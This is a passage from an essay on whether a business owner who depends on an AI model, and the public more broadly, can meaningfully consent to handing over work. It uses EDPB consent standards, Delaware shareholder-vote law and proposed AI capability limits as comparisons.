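The most serious objection is that a request may come when the owner can no longer refuse. If refusing would close the clinic for six weeks, we learn little from her agreement. Her consent would also be invalid under the EDPB's standard, which rules out consent where there is an imbalance of power or a penalty for refusing.

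This is the main reason to ask before the 14th handover and not after the 40th. If that time has passed, the company can still restore her ability to refuse and then ask. Suppose closing for six weeks would cost her $60,000, but two temporary clerks could keep the office open for two months for $16,000 while she hired permanent ones. If the company offered to pay for the clerks, she could realistically refuse. If it won't make that offer, it can hardly cite her staying as evidence that she is content.

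Asking has some value even when the choices are poor. Stradley Ronon's *Shareholder Approval Is Required Under Delaware Law* describes a case in which Delaware's supreme court ruled that insolvency did not allow a company's board to skip the shareholder vote. Shareholders of a failing company may know of a better buyer, or bargain for better terms. In 2023 the legislature allowed companies to transfer pledged assets to the lender without a vote if, for example, the assets are worth no more than the debt they cancel, in which case shareholders have little left to decide.

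An owner who depends on the assistant is usually in a better position than those shareholders. Even if she can't do without it, she might insist on deciding again which matters reach her, or on having a person check the invoices. She can freely consent to those terms even if she isn't free to give up the assistant. The company could then say that she had agreed to the new terms, but not to becoming dependent.

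A request for the public's consent would have to come while enough people could still do the work, because a whole society couldn't hire temporary staff from outside while it learned to run itself again. The limits on AI that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed in November 2026 wouldn't provide for such a request. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, in The Next Web, reports that AI companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit on how far AI may exceed human ability. Altman and Brockman also said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. But their proposal depends on whether the next step is safe, and the companies could pass every limit without anyone asking the public how much it wanted to hand over.
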